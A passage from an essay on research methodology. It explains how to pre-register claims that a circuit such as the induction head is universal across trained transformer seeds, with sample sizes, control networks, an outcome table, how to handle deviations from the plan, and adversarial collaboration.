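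Refuting the claim requires a separate calculation. If the share were 95%, nine or more failures in 93 runs would occur only about 4% of the time, so nine or more failures refute the claim at the same level. Two to eight failures, a wide range, leave the claim undecided but can still support a weaker one. For instance, four failures would support the claim that more than 90% of runs contain C.

### An example registration

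The induction circuit is a good example because it has a known alternative, the position-copying method that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. In "Mrs Novak sneezed, so Mrs", the standard circuit depends on what an earlier attention head records at "Novak", while the alternative depends on what an earlier head records at the second "Mrs".

A second sentence, "Dr Novak sneezed, so Mrs", can separate the two. The researcher runs the model on both sentences and copies what the first-layer heads wrote in the "Dr" sentence into the "Mrs" sentence, at one word only:

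| Where the researcher copies | Standard circuit (C) predicts | Position-copying rival predicts |
|---|---|---|
| At "Novak" | The later head loses track of "Novak" | Almost no change |
| At the second "Mrs" | Almost no change | The later head loses track of "Novak" |

The registered claim is that at least 95% of runs in the stated scope contain C. The thresholds here are illustrative. A real team would set them from pilot runs and exclude those runs from the test.

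1. Scope: two-layer transformers with attention layers only and eight heads per layer, trained with the AdamW optimizer on one named dataset for a fixed number of steps. Runs differ only in seed.
2. Sampling: draw 93 seeds from a public random source after the registration date. Replace a run only if it crashes. A run that finishes training but can't continue a repeated sequence counts as a failure.
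3. Matching rule: show each network random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated once. Pick the second-layer head that attends most strongly from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. On new sequences, this head must give that token at least 40% of its attention.
4. Interventions: make both swaps on new repeated sequences. A run contains C if the first swap at least halves both the head's attention to the right token and the probability of the right answer. The second swap shows whether the run also uses the rival.
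5. Specificity: the first swap must work on tokens that played no part in choosing the head. The same swap at an unrelated position must change the head's attention by less than a tenth.
6. Null baseline: apply the whole procedure to 59 trained networks in which the second layer cannot read the first layer's output. They cannot contain C, so none may pass.
7. Instrument checks: build C by hand into 59 networks and the rival into another 59, adding random noise to the other weights. All of the first group must pass and none of the second.
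8. Analysis: publish the code with the registration. Complete items 6 and 7 first, then analyse the 93 runs together, once.

The rule for crashes is strict because a looser one would make monster-barring easier. The swaps use values from a real sentence because extreme values can make a test too easy. *Poking and editing the circuits* describes an experiment that pushed a neuron far outside its normal range. Most candidate circuits passed, probably because the network's activation function flattens out there and makes them behave alike. The registration also avoids automated circuit searches. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the circuits these searches find vary, and that no method was consistently more stable than the others.

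Hand-built networks can expose a faulty procedure, but a procedure that works on them might still miss messier circuits in trained networks. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits. The hard-coded ones met its criteria, while those found in trained transformers did so to varying degrees. Even a small miss rate could make the universality test much harder to pass. If the procedure missed C in 2% of the networks that have it, a true share of 99% would look like 97%, and the chance of passing would fall from 76% to 23%.

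False positives matter less here. If the procedure reports C in none of 59 control networks, this shows that it wrongly reports C in fewer than 5% of such networks. Allowing for a 5% rate would raise the number of runs needed from 93 to 98.

| Outcome | Verdict | What the team may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Any error on the control or hand-built networks | Test void | Repair the procedure and repeat the checks before analysing the 93 runs |
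| More than five runs crash | Test void | Find the cause and draw new seeds |
| No failures or one | Claim supported | Test a wider scope |
| Two to eight failures | Undecided | Report the count; register a larger sample of new runs |
| Nine or more failures | Claim refuted | Give up the claim or propose a narrower one |
| Nine or more, and most failing runs use the rival | Claim refuted | Named revision: at least 95% of runs contain C or the rival |
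| Nine or more, and most failing runs gain C when trained for twice as long | Claim refuted | Named revision: at least 95% contain C after the longer training |

Each named revision must be tested on 93 new runs, since the failing networks suggested it and can't also count as evidence for it. If the team tests both revisions, it has two chances of a lucky pass, so it should use 110 new runs for each, again with at most one failure. The original claim stays refuted even if a revision passes.

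Requiring longer training is a more valuable revision than accepting either mechanism, because it keeps the same circuit and predicts when that circuit will appear. Accepting either mechanism replaces the claim about C with a looser one, and Lakatos would have wanted the paper to say so openly.

A registration could also list its less testable assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* recommends that researchers test each one, show how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed, or at least say what finding would count against it. One assumption here is that the circuit occupies a single second-layer head.

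### When new runs are expensive

Training 93 tiny transformers is cheap, but almost nobody could afford to train 93 large language models. With nine models and no failures, a team could support only the claim that more than 71% contain C. With one model, a success would give almost no information about the share of models that contain C. A failure would be more informative, because it would happen only one time in 20 if the share were 95%. A sensible plan might be to measure the share in small models and register the prediction that C will also appear in a specified large one, provided that the instruments have passed their checks at that size.

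Researchers can also save effort within each network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats interventions as repeated draws from a population and uses statistics that remain valid whenever the researcher stops testing. This can reduce the number of inputs and interventions tested, but not the number of networks needed for a claim about seeds.

Researchers could use public checkpoints instead of training their own models. Nosek and colleagues accept registrations for existing data if the researchers haven't seen the relevant results, and recommend that they disclose what they do know. Bali and colleagues' published models include many configurations with 50 seeds each. The test needs 59, but a team could train the other nine from the same recipe. The Pythia seeds would be less suitable for testing the induction circuit, because Trott has already reported on heads that attend to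 the preceding token, which is the circuit's first step, and researchers who have read that paper would not be fully blind to the results.

Registering every experiment would be a nuisance for a team that runs dozens of small ones a week. Nosek and colleagues suggest treating the first run of an experiment as exploration and, if it finds something interesting, using its design and code as the registration for a repeat. Teams with a fixed set of networks can explore half of them and leave the other half unexamined. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, think registration probably suits controlled experiments and performance benchmarks, but see less value in it for design work and theory. By that standard, a claim that a circuit is universal should be registered, though the first detailed study of the circuit need not be.

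Recording predictions in advance can take little effort. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, saved its predictions in dated files and recorded a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper states that these were local records and not a third-party registry, so outsiders have to trust the dates. A public archive would remove that need.

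### Changing the plan

*Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, reports that researchers rarely follow a pre-registration perfectly, and that most changes in psychology are either unreported or reported unsystematically. Rubin thinks that allowing changes defeats the purpose of pre-registration, at least by Mayo's standard. Suppose a team plans to use one statistical test but switches to another when the data violate its assumptions. Over many repetitions of the study, it would sometimes use each test, which gives a false claim two ways to pass. If the team may make any reasonable change, nobody can calculate the test's severity, because the number of ways to pass is unknown.

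Lakens is more relaxed about deviations in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, arguing that a change can raise a test's severity as well as lower it, and can make a conclusion more valid. This seems right when the change corrects a plain mistake, such as registered code that reads the wrong layer, because nobody learns anything from running that code as planned. But Rubin is right that the original error rate no longer applies after the change.

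Researchers who study small networks can usually avoid the dilemma because they can train more networks. A team that finds a flaw in its plan after training 93 networks can call those runs a pilot, correct the plan and train 93 more, whereas a psychologist who finds a flaw after testing 100 infants may have no way to test another 100. The team should still publish the pilot results, because a team that restarted after every disappointing count would eventually get a favorable one.

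### Registering with an opponent

When two groups disagree, they can write the registration together, which is called adversarial collaboration. Nosek and colleagues think competing predictions suit registration well because one result can favour one theory over another. The sceptic could prepare the control networks and hand them over without saying which contain C.

The dispute over the Clock algorithm would be a good candidate for pre-registration. The McGill group expects the first layer of a trained transformer to form a disc or a torus, not the ring of a Clock. Both teams could agree on a training recipe, a way to tell the shapes apart and a number of new networks to train. They would first have to settle whether a Clock has to form a ring in that layer, because Zhong and colleagues identified their algorithms largely from output scores. If they couldn't agree on that, they would be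 disagreeing about the definition of a Clock, which training more networks would not resolve.
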